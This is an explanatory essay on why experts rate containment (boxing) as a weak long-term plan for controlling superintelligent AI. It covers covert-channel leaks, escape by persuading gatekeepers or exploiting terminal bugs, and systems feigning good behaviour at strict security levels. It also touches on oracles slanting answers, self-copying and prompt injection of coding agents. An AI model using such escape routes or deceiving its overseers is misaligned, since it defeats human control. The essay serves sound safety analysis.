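# Why many experts rate containment the weakest long-term plan for controlling advanced AI

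## What containment is, and the strategies it is compared with

Containment means running an AI system in a restricted environment, so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators permit. Many writers call it boxing or, in the older language of computer security, confinement. The idea comes up most often in debates about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and containment is meant to limit the harm it could then do. Many writers on AI safety accept containment as a precaution but doubt that it could control such a system permanently.

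In a simple example of containment, an AI system runs on a computer in a locked room with no network connection. It runs inside a sandbox, a computing environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. One cable leads to a terminal next door, where an engineer types questions and reads the answers. The locked room, the lack of a network connection and the sandbox make up the box, and the cable is the permitted channel. The engineer is the gatekeeper, the person who could release the system or act on its output. Because this system only answers questions, it is called an oracle.

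Suppose the engineer asks for a cheaper battery electrolyte and gets back forty steps of chemistry. The text might contain characters that exploit a bug in the terminal program. It might persuade the engineer to plug in a network cable. A laboratory might follow all forty steps and make something whose purpose nobody there understands. The system might also send a signal by a path that nobody had thought of as a channel. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. All of these are escapes, even if the system's code never leaves the room, because the system gains access or influence that its operators did not permit. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information or effects pass between the system and the world.

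### From computer security to AI

The problem is older than the worry about superintelligence. Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are crude, such as writing the data into a file that the owner collects later or sending the owner a message. Others are harder to stop. For example, the owner has to see a copy of the bill for the service, so the program can encode data in the bill. Standardizing the bill's format cuts that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures.

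Lampson's cleverest example uses file locks. Some operating systems don't let one program read a file while another is writing to it. A confined program can therefore hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and an accomplice program learns the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files act as clocks to keep the programs in step. The confined program can leak a stream of bits this way while only opening files it has permission to read. It can also vary its use of the processor and disk while the accomplice watches the machine speed up and slow down. That signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the program has any effect on the machine's speed. The noise only makes the leak slower.

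He called these last channels covert, because they were never meant to carry information. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would prevent every leak, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because the ban would have to include requests to the operating system, which can leak information even when they look innocent. He proposed instead an operating system that the customer trusts, whose designers list every channel and let the customer dictate what goes into each one, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating fake disk traffic. He thought this was feasible, but conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and that enforcement might require substantial resources. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 comment that the ordinary channels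 could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the problem to AI. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a "leakproof" box, from which no information reaches the outside world. Yampolskiy offered a protocol for a more secure box, which he hoped might at least delay the harm.

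An AI system may be easier to contain than Lampson's programs in one respect: his leaks all needed an accomplice outside, and the AI system may have none. Sending Morse code through a cooling fan achieves nothing if nobody is listening. But AI also raises a problem that Lampson set aside. He wanted to stop a program from informing anyone except the customer who ran it. He noticed that a bad answer might also harm the customer, but saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program itself. With a contained AI system, this problem becomes central, because the person authorised to read the answers is also the most obvious target. The entry on boxing at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, therefore lists two challenges: keeping the system from interacting with the world, and keeping it from convincing its keeper to let it out.

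### The other strategies

The most familiar classification of the alternatives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided methods of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists several forms of capability control, including boxing, incentives to cooperate, "stunting" (limiting the system's faculties or its information) and tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary. Motivation selection includes writing acceptable goals into the system directly, or starting from a mind with decent motives and enhancing it. Motivation selection is an early name for part of what researchers now call alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.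 A commentary on the book's chapter about these methods, published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stresses that people would have to put both kinds in place before the system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be too strong for anyone to impose them.

In his 2025 essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a newer version of the same division, between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling the options open to it. Among the ways of closing off options, he distinguishes oversight from fixed barriers. In a prison, the guards provide oversight and the bars are a barrier. Bostrom's scheme puts both under one heading, but they fail differently, since guards have to notice a problem and react in time, while the bars have to be adequate before the prisoner arrives.

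Neither scheme has a natural place for the choice not to build the system, but *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the whole field of proposals, does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains.) It sorts proposals into societal measures such as regulation or a ban, external constraints on the system, and internal constraints built into its design. Confinement is an external constraint. Oracles, which only answer questions, appear under internal constraints, presumably because they depend on their design as well as their confinement. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp.

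These maps yield four strategies. Containment restricts what a system can reach, while alignment addresses what it is trying to do. Oversight has people or other systems watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Halting or restricting development prevents a dangerous system from being built, or at least delays it. Real projects combine these strategies. The engineer in the example above, for instance, is part of both containment and oversight.

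If the strategies combine, it may seem odd to rank them at all. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, make the relation precise with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant might fail. Catastrophe in their tree requires six conditions at once:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds the system that starts the process;
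- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the system safe goals fail;
- the system does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

They use "containment" more broadly than most writers, to mean anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including other AIs that police it. Blocking any one of the six conditions is enough. Halting development targets the second condition, and alignment targets the fourth.

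Barrett and Baum attach no probabilities to the tree, but invented ones can illustrate the dispute. If containment fails with probability *c* and alignment fails independently with probability *a*, the chance that both fail is *c* × *a*. When *c* is one in ten and *a* is one in five, that chance is one in fifty, a tenth of what it would be without containment. If the system then grows capable enough to push *c* close to 1, the chance rises to nearly one in five, and containment contributes almost nothing. People who rate containment low can accept that it helps in the first case, but they expect the second.

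### Three jobs for a box

Whether *c* stays small depends a great deal on what the keepers want the box to do.

The least ambitious use of containment is to protect a test. Developers have to run a new system to learn what it can do, and running it may itself be dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, illustrate this with a very capable system trained only to get a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them execute arbitrary code and set the score to the largest number the score field can hold. A capable system could find the same bugs, then look for flaws in the software that runs the game because exploiting them might raise the score further, and eventually execute code on the server. The box they want would prevent this and keep the logs accurate, so that developers could see what the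 system really computed. This job is made easier by the fact that the test ends, the developers can wipe the machine afterwards, and they need only a measurement from the system.

A box can also limit a system in everyday use, such as an oracle that answers customers' questions or a coding assistant with access to a single folder. This is harder than protecting a test, since the system now has to do useful work and every restriction has some drawback. Babcock and colleagues call containment "light" when it is about as burdensome for developers as adopting a software library, and "heavy" when it severely hinders the system's performance, development or usefulness. Commercial users will resist the heavy kind. Still, if the system is not much cleverer than the people and software guarding it, the guards have a fair chance of spotting an escape attempt and can often fix the flaw that allowed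 it. Carlsmith also thinks that controlling an AI's options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence.

The remaining job is to hold a superintelligence indefinitely, and much of the difficulty comes from the length of time. A box with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day has a more than 98 percent chance of getting through a two-week test, but a less than 3 percent chance of lasting ten years. The ten-year figure is optimistic, because it assumes the daily risk stays fixed even though the superintelligence has all that time to look for weaknesses.

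The low rating concerns this third job. Yampolskiy, who has done as much as anyone to design better boxes, thinks long-term secure confinement is unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time". Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the field's apparent consensus is much the same. *Superintelligence 13* also points out that boxing a superintelligence in one laboratory, however securely, does not stop a less careful laboratory from building another without a box. Even a box that held would therefore work rather like a slowdown in research, useful for the extra time and what people do with it.

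### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a box for this job has many versions, and most of them share one skeleton:

1. A useful system needs channels to the outside world.
2. Channels leave routes that the keepers have not foreseen.
3. A more capable system finds more of those routes.
4. The harm an escaped system could do grows with the same capability, so the protection fails when it matters most.

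The premise about usefulness rules out sealing the box completely, and Chalmers observed that even watching a system lets some information out. The premise about unforeseen routes extends Lampson's concession about covert channels to persuasion and advice with hidden consequences.

Carlsmith explains why capability should matter. He expects advanced systems to have what he calls superhuman strategies, a term he uses for two kinds of plan. Some are plans that people could not have come up with themselves, so no designer would have blocked them beforehand. Others are plans that people cannot recognise as harmful even while they unfold, so a gatekeeper who reads every word is little help against them.

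The argument falls short of a proof because it assumes that the system gets better at finding ways out faster than its keepers get better at closing them. If the keepers improve at the same pace, greater capability alone does not give the system an advantage. Carlsmith allows that controlling the environment could in principle contain even a superintelligence. He adds that designing the barriers and monitoring the system would probably take superhuman help, and that the helpers would themselves have to be safe. The keepers would then need trustworthy AI to run the containment, though containment was largely supposed to let them do without it.

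The four premises also don't cover motive. A system with no inclination to leave could stay in a flawed box for years without exploiting the flaw. Babcock and colleagues argue that the people containing a system should not count on this, because many ordinary goals would give a system that understood its situation some reason to take over its test environment or copy itself to other computers. They add that not all motives would have this effect. Alignment is the attempt to build a system with motives that don't, so containment is hardest when alignment has already failed.

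## What experts have said about containment's rank

Several well-known writers on AI safety have said that containment cannot hold a superintelligence. This doesn't establish that containment is the weakest plan, because other plans could do as badly or worse, and few of these writers compared it with each of alignment, oversight and a halt to development. Larger groups of experts have answered surveys about AI safety, but most of the questions were about other topics.

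### The written verdicts

Sotala and Yampolskiy make the broadest statement in their 2015 survey of proposals, where they describe a consensus that external constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but are "useless against truly superintelligent ones". They hedge this with "seems to be", which is fair because they inferred the consensus from reading, not from a poll. They cite six works for the underlying argument, including two by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. Others are by Chalmers, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and by Bostrom with his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg.

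This consensus covers both confinement and what Sotala and Yampolskiy call AGI enforcement, a form of oversight in which AI systems watch and restrain other AI systems. Because the consensus is against both, the sentence taken at face value gives no reason to rate containment below enforcement. Sotala and Yampolskiy do distinguish the two slightly. They argue that enforcement only works if most of the enforcing systems have good values, so it depends on alignment and hardly counts as a separate strategy.

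Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared too late for them to take into account. It treats capability control as a temporary supplement to motivation selection, so it does rank containment below alignment. Yampolskiy went further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that capability control is "generally agreed" to be at best a temporary measure and not a long-term solution. He cites one source for this, apparently Bostrom's book, since he gives the same reference for the division between capability control and motivational control. General agreement may well exist, but one book by a leading advocate of the view is weak evidence for it.

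Yampolskiy's paper is also of limited help in ranking strategies, because Yampolskiy is pessimistic about all of them. The paper mainly argues that no method can fully control advanced AI, and that people can hope for safer systems but never for a completely safe one. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, in which containment and every other method fail. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe as 99 percent.

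In the paper, Yampolskiy quotes a useful distinction from Yudkowsky. People who call something impossible may have a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or they may mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admits that he has always used the word in the weaker sense. Most written verdicts on boxing are also of this kind, although some authors have attempted proofs.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, comes closest to stating a rank. The abstract describes boxing as something people consider a "low-quality possible solution", but doesn't identify those people. Turchin writes that alignment seems the best solution, that attempts to control an unaligned superintelligence "will certainly fail", and that boxing is an auxiliary defence suited to systems short of superintelligence. Turchin evidently thinks an auxiliary defence can still be worth a great deal of work, since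 the paper goes on to design a box with several layers and more than fifty separate measures. Turchin ranks alignment first because it would be the best solution to have, whether or not anyone can achieve it, and concedes that nobody had found a perfect way to align AI as of 2021.

### What the same authors say in containment's favour

Sotala and Yampolskiy call boxing valuable as a first line of defence. They imagine a research team that unexpectedly builds a generally intelligent system. Such a team would probably have spent little on security, but its system might still be limited enough for a simple box to contain it. They suggest developing cheap confinement software that anyone could install, which would help in that situation. They recommend this cautiously, because a team that runs a basic confinement protocol may feel it has done enough and take no further precautions.

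Their closing shortlists are more revealing than the remark about consensus. For the medium term, they pick out five approaches as the most promising:

- regulation;
- merging people with machines;
- confinement;
- oracles;
- "motivational weaknesses", such as a strong preference for short-term rewards, which would make a system easier to control from outside.

A later version of the survey, published as a book chapter, lists confinement among its short-term recommendations instead. Its only long-term recommendations are value learning (systems that learn what people value) and human-like architectures. It describes value learning as the most reliable approach "if it could be made to work".

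In this survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy rate some alternatives below containment. They reject giving up the technology because, they argue, nobody has ever permanently given up a general technology with so many uses, and they see no theoretical reason to expect it in future. They also judge three ways of instilling good values unworkable, including reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward a system for ethical choices and leave it to work out the rules. They object that this method is safe only while people can stop the system from getting its rewards some other way, which means it depends on a kind of containment.

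Read as a ranking, the 2015 survey puts confinement above a halt and above one prominent approach to alignment, at least for the medium term, but well below value learning for the long term. The order changes because Sotala and Yampolskiy weigh both how well a strategy might eventually work against a superintelligence and how much of it people can use now. They see value learning as promising against a superintelligence, but little of it is usable now. Engineers can already build boxes, but the two expect even the best of them to fail in the end. A halt would work for as long as everybody observed it, which they doubt everybody would.

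These experts think containment, even at its best, can achieve less than the other strategies they discuss. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the popular version.

### What the surveys asked

Four surveys published between 2023 and 2025 don't show whether this view extends beyond a few authors. They asked about AI risks or safety measures, but none asked experts to choose between containment, alignment, oversight and a halt.

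*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a ranking. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers invited rated areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, from a list of 105. For each area, respondents used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average answers importance and tractability, and multiplied the two to get a "promise" score. They ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both.

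No area on the list is called containment or boxing, but six are similar because they concern what a system can reach, which tools it has, or how to handle a system that its operators don't trust. The table compares these six with one oversight area and three alignment techniques.

| Strategy | Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
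| Containment | Evaluating which tools are safe to give AI agents | 20 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 9 |
| Containment | Confidential computing and environment isolation | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Containment | Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Containment | Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 58 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Containment | Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 62 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 5 |
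| Oversight | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Alignment | Debate (models criticise each other's reasoning for a human judge) | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Alignment | Iterated distillation and amplification (weaker AIs help to train stronger ones) | 47 | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
| Alignment | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 |

The survey does not support the idea that experts rank containment last. The six areas closest to containment rank from 15th to 62nd, and the bottom three areas are theoretical questions about how deep learning works. The six have simple averages of 4.2 for importance and 3.3 for tractability. The five techniques that O'Brien and colleagues group under "scalable oversight and alignment" average 3.6 and 3.3 on the same measures, and three of them appear in the table. However, monitoring of agents ranks above all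 six containment areas, which gives some support for rating oversight above containment.

These figures are weak evidence, though. Four people rated the area about models copying themselves, and if one of them had rated it one step more tractable, it would have risen from 58th to a tie for 52nd. O'Brien and colleagues also encouraged people to rate only the fields they knew, so security specialists probably rated isolation while alignment researchers rated debate. The ranking may partly reflect how enthusiastic each group is about its own work, which nobody can check because the responses were anonymous.

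These areas also match boxing only loosely. "Control mechanisms for untrusted models" includes a lot of monitoring and could just as well count as oversight. Research on environment isolation involves sandboxes, but much of it aims to protect a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. Defenses against theft help somewhat with containing a model, but the two goals call for different designs.

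Access control has the widest gap of any area between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75), and preventing self-copying has a gap of 1.25. O'Brien and colleagues take such gaps to mean that the work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. This partly fits the written verdicts, since the few people who rated these areas thought the problems mattered but did not expect modest funding to solve them. However, they were asked about the next $10 million, and a good use of that money can be a poor long-term plan. O'Brien and colleagues also left out governance, so their ranking could not include a halt.

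In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 of the 303 experts they had approached. They asked whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One measure, similar to a halt, was to set "intolerable risk thresholds", limits that oblige a company to stop developing and deploying a model as soon as the model crosses them. Depending on the kind of risk, between 51 and 78 percent of the experts agreed that this would be effective.

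The measure in this list most like a box is filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which controls its permitted channels. It did about as well, with 51 to 84 percent. Both measures are among the eight that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. Capability restrictions and harmlessness training are not. Capability restrictions would deny a deployed model such things as web browsing and long independent tasks, and are arguably closer to containment than filtering is. Harmlessness training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is related to the approach that Sotala and Yampolskiy had called unworkable. The top-ranked measures let outsiders see what companies are doing, such as reporting safety incidents (70 to 91 percent) and independent audits before release.

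This survey is almost useless for judging long-term containment because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and supervised by a competent regulator. That assumption was reasonable for advising on the European Union's AI Act. But the case against boxing a superintelligence is that nobody could execute it well enough, so a respondent who thought containment hopeless for that reason could still have marked it as effective. The survey also concerned the large commercial models of 2024, such as GPT-4o, which nobody considered superintelligent.

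In an older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), respondents agreed with nearly every practice, so the results show little about how they would rank them. Of 92 invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. A majority supported 49 of the 50 practices, average support was 85 percent, and only 4.5 percent of all ratings expressed disagreement. Safety restrictions on how people use a model got 98 percent support, as did independent audits and several other practices. The most disputed practice was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which resembles a mild form of slowing down, and 16 percent opposed it.

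Field's survey is the only one of the four that directly measures confidence in external control. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the 111 who responded rated nine statements on a five-point scale. None of the statements mentions boxing, but one reads "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". An off switch is not a box, but both are forms of capability control and have to work whether or not the system cooperates. Overall, 35 percent agreed with the off-switch statement, and the average rating was 2.76, slightly toward disagreement. Academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71, and safety researchers 1.29, close to the lowest possible rating.

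That gap is striking, but the sample of safety researchers was very small. Every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven. Most of them came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged.

Field also asked when, if ever, people should build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon tended to trust the off switch, averaging 3.4, while those who said "never" had the least confidence in it, averaging 1.8. These views are consistent, but they also mean that opinions about controlling a finished system are linked to opinions about restricting development, and to how dangerous people expect AI to be.

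O'Brien and colleagues write that the earlier surveys they knew of covered governance practices or general attitudes and did not rank technical areas against each other. An overlooked poll from before 2025 is therefore unlikely to settle how experts rank containment. Its low rating rests on written judgements by a fairly small group of people.

### Who counts as an expert

In Field's survey, answers differed between groups of experts. Machine-learning academics were split on whether people can always switch off a badly behaved system, while the few safety researchers in the sample almost all rejected the idea. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety concepts explains part of the difference. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Babcock and colleagues' warning that many ordinary goals give a system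 some reason to escape. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

Safety researchers may agree about containment because they have studied the problem, in which case others would come to agree if they read more. But people who find the arguments persuasive are also more likely to become safety researchers, and people who find them silly have little reason to learn the field's vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. A critic could fairly say that safety researchers are a group already inclined to be pessimistic about containment. A defender could reply that questions of safety should still be judged by people who have studied them.

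The people who wrote the verdicts are an even smaller group, and they rely on one another's work. Yampolskiy co-wrote the 2015 survey that reported a consensus and, five years later, wrote the paper that called it general agreement. Bostrom co-wrote one of the six works behind the consensus and is apparently the only source for the general agreement. Within a few pages, Turchin draws on Bostrom, Yudkowsky and five works that Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote. Even Field sorted the survey's nine statements using a taxonomy by Yampolskiy. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes four similar verdicts much weaker evidence than four reached separately. They are closer to one argument that several people have examined and accepted.

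None of these authors can have learned from experience either, since nobody has tried to contain a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and that people develop reliable judgement mainly where they get quick feedback on their mistakes. Feedback on a forecast several decades ahead comes late, if at all. Judgements about whether a box can hold a superintelligence are even more doubtful, because there has been no feedback on them. Security engineers do get regular feedback on ordinary sandboxes, so a survey of their opinions on boxing would be useful, although they too would be extrapolating to a kind of system they have never tested.

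Yampolskiy and Turchin have both written long papers on how to improve containment, and neither expects it to hold a superintelligence. Their doubts count in favour of the low ranking, because researchers usually speak well of the approach they work on.

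## Why a tighter box makes a less useful system

The experts who rate containment low mostly rely on the same argument, so their rating can be no better than that argument. The argument starts from the premise that a useful system needs channels to the outside world. Chalmers gave the standard defence of this premise in 2010.

### The leakproof box

Chalmers wanted people to be able to check that a powerful AI was benign before giving it access to the world. He suggested building it inside a simulated world whose laws rule out any action that would let something out. The AI could act freely there, and even create more capable successors, while its makers watched and decided whether to release it.

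To be useful or interesting, an AI confined to a virtual world has to affect people somehow, and they must at least observe it. But observing it lets information out of the virtual world, so the box leaks. If people never look, the box may stay tight, but they had no reason to build the AI. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless.

A perfectly sealed box is possible but pointless. Anyone could seal a computer in concrete and leave it running, but nobody would gain anything from it. Chalmers's argument counts any information as a leak, though a single bit may do no harm. Lampson's standardised bill still leaked a few bits, but the customer was far better off than if the program had leaked the whole file. The argument therefore rules out a useful box that leaks nothing, but it doesn't settle how much information can safely pass through an imperfect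 one.

Chalmers applied the same reasoning to information going in. An AI that has read human texts can learn enough psychology to work out what would make its observers release it, so a strict box has to keep out both conversation and facts about people. Even then, he thought, the design of the virtual world might reveal something about its designers. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AI unaware of humans would be less likely to manipulate them but could do far fewer kinds of task.

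Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) point out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that a tighter box also hinders alignment. A system can learn what people value only from information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them. A box that keeps this information out therefore blocks value learning, one of the two approaches that Sotala and Yampolskiy found most promising for the long term.

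Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems. He expected that people could study an AI safely there for a time and then relax the barriers in stages, allowing limited communication first and access to the physical world later.

### Between sealed and open

Most later proposals look for a setting between these extremes. Yampolskiy proposed a series of security levels that runs from no communication to unrestricted communication. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, operators would start at a strict level and step down until the system can communicate as much as they want.

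The weakness of this procedure is that operators decide where to stop based on what they want from the system, and as they loosen the restrictions they learn only that nothing has gone wrong yet. A system that intended to escape and understood the procedure would behave well at the strict levels to reach the loose ones.

Yampolskiy preferred an intermediate level at which people ask only "safe questions", which a person could have answered without help from a superintelligence. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits in a single bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. If the AI lies, the scientist loses three years, as they would have after an unlucky guess.

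The benefit is modest. If exactly one of the cures works, guessing leads to it after four and a half years on average, and a truthful AI cuts this to three. The benefit grows quickly with the number of options, but so does the risk. With 1,024 candidates, the AI needs only ten bits to name the right one, whereas testing them one after another would take about 1,500 years on average. It is then hard to argue that people could have found the answer unaided. A hostile AI also has many more candidates to choose from, and might pick one whose side effects appear only after decades.

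*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) analyses a more general version, the low-bandwidth oracle. Its operators estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, then permit only shorter ones. Suppose they decide that five bits are safe, which allows 32 different answers. If their question has 1,024 possible answers, they might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But the two oracles could each supply a harmless half of a dangerous message. The paper considers this method safe only if the operators can check and reward the first answer before they run the second oracle. In many cases they can't, because half an answer often means nothing on its own.

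Both designs also limit an AI to choosing from a list that people have already written, so it cannot contribute an idea that isn't on the list. Babcock and colleagues observed in 2016 that restricting a system to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would make it far less useful and much harder to study.

A full oracle, which may answer any question in ordinary language, avoids that limit. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this design at length in 2012. An oracle could supply the battery recipe from the earlier example, or explain a disease that nobody understands. However, its answers can be harmful even if it is perfectly contained and has no aim of harming anyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of an oracle that needs more computing power to answer accurately and might slant its answers to get it, accepting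 some errors now for better accuracy later. Another oracle, built to answer as many questions as possible, might steer people towards asking easy ones.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists some of the controls that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered. Operators could limit the oracle to "yes" and "no", which brings back the problem of the list, or reset it after every question so that it cannot manipulate someone over many conversations. But a reset also prevents it from building on earlier work, which matters for any long research project. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the three researchers concede in their 2012 paper that an AI has many ways around a reset and that the method suits only certain designs.

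The people reading the answers may also stop checking them. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite APACHE, a much simpler program that advised doctors. Researchers worried that as the medical community came to trust it, doctors would follow its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. An official who wants to avoid blame also has a reason to do whatever the system advises. When people follow a system's advice this way, restricting it to giving advice has much the same effect as letting it act.

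### Counting the uses

If every useful setting carries some risk, operators could accept a small risk per use and limit the number of uses. Turchin proposes this for an oracle with human-level or greater intelligence. Suppose each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. For Turchin's figure of 1,000 uses, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 percent.

The result depends heavily on *n*. Turchin counts every answer from an oracle and every command to a household robot as a use. By that count, each command an AI agent runs is also a use, and agents run a great many. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, describes the code they execute as short-lived and frequent. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes one agent that runs one command a minute for eight hours a day.

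| Uses | Chance of no disaster | Time for one agent to reach this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 2 working days |
| 10,000 | 37% | 21 working days |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 208 working days |

A company with a thousand such agents would run 120 million commands in a working year. To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, it would have to keep the risk per command to roughly one in a billion. Turchin arrives at a similar figure for self-driving cars. A good one should make at most one fatal error in a million hours of driving, or one wrong decision in 3.6 billion seconds.

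The table shows that a limit of 1,000 uses is incompatible with how people use AI once it becomes helpful. It isn't a forecast, because today's coding agents are presumably much less likely than a superhuman oracle to cause a catastrophe with any single command.

The calculation assumes that each use carries the same risk and that the uses are independent. Without these assumptions, the odds can be better. Suppose the operators think there is a 50% chance that their box has no flaw and a 50% chance that it has one that causes disaster once in 5,000 uses. The average risk is still 1 in 10,000 per use, but the chance of getting through 100,000 uses without a disaster rises to about one half, because a box with no flaw never causes one. The risk can also grow with use, because a system that remembers earlier sessions can learn about its operators, and operators who have read 9,000 harmless answers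 will probably read the next one less carefully.

The starting figure is a bigger problem, because Turchin chose it as an example and nobody has measured it. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, operators would need about 30,000 uses without a disaster, thirty times as many as Turchin wanted to allow. The figure also changes as systems improve. Turchin thinks people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without endangering the world, but could not safely run one with an IQ of 1,000 even once, though he admits that IQ is a poor measure for such minds. A limit on uses therefore helps only for systems between these extremes. Turchin guesses that a system equal to ten people is safe and one equal to a thousand is not, and calls the lower figure an intuitive bet.

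He also suggests getting more out of each use. Instead of asking an oracle thousands of questions about life-extending drugs, researchers could ask it once for the code of a simpler AI that searches for such drugs. This reduces the number of uses, but that one use is likely to be riskier, because a program can carry far more information than a "yes" or "no" and has many more places to hide something.

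### Why owners loosen the box

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that an AI free to act on its own could serve its creators better than a confined one, and that this makes universal confinement less likely. They expect the pressure to loosen confinement to be greatest where decisions must be fast and there is competition. Trading algorithms already decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Armed forces have been moving operators from "in the loop", where a weapon fires only on their order, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene.

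The delay is a problem in ordinary office work too. If an engineer takes one minute to approve each command, a job of 200 commands takes more than three hours of the engineer's attention. A rival who lets the agent run unattended saves those hours on every such job.

*Sandlock* describes coding agents that run on developers' own machines, where they edit files, install packages, run tests and call services over the network. The sandbox it proposes would deny an agent access to the rest of the developer's home directory by default and limit network requests to particular sites or pages. It would also let the software in charge of the agent tighten the rules while the agent works. These restrictions are sensible, but they only reduce an agent's broad access, whereas Yampolskiy's procedure starts with almost no access.

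The same paper explains why a tighter sandbox cannot remove all the danger. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The attack exploits a combination of the agent's permissions. A single sandbox can't break up that combination without making the agent less useful, because a legitimate step often needs all of those permissions.

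*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats to AI agents and defences against them, notes that sandboxing can slow a system down, which creates a trade-off between safety and usability. Faster hardware or better software may reduce the slowdown, but neither can restore a function that the sandbox is designed to block, such as sending email.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues considered how much containment developers would accept. They thought responsible researchers who knew they were close to human-level AI would probably tolerate "medium" containment, which keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Examples are extra supervision from outside the system and measures to stop it from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment, such as running the whole system in encrypted form or putting its data centre somewhere very inaccessible, would make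 anyone who used it fall behind in a race. They also warn that a developer may tolerate a restrictive box for a while and then break a vital part of it to get around the restrictions. Even physical isolation from the internet can fail this way, when someone adds a connection to solve a technical problem.

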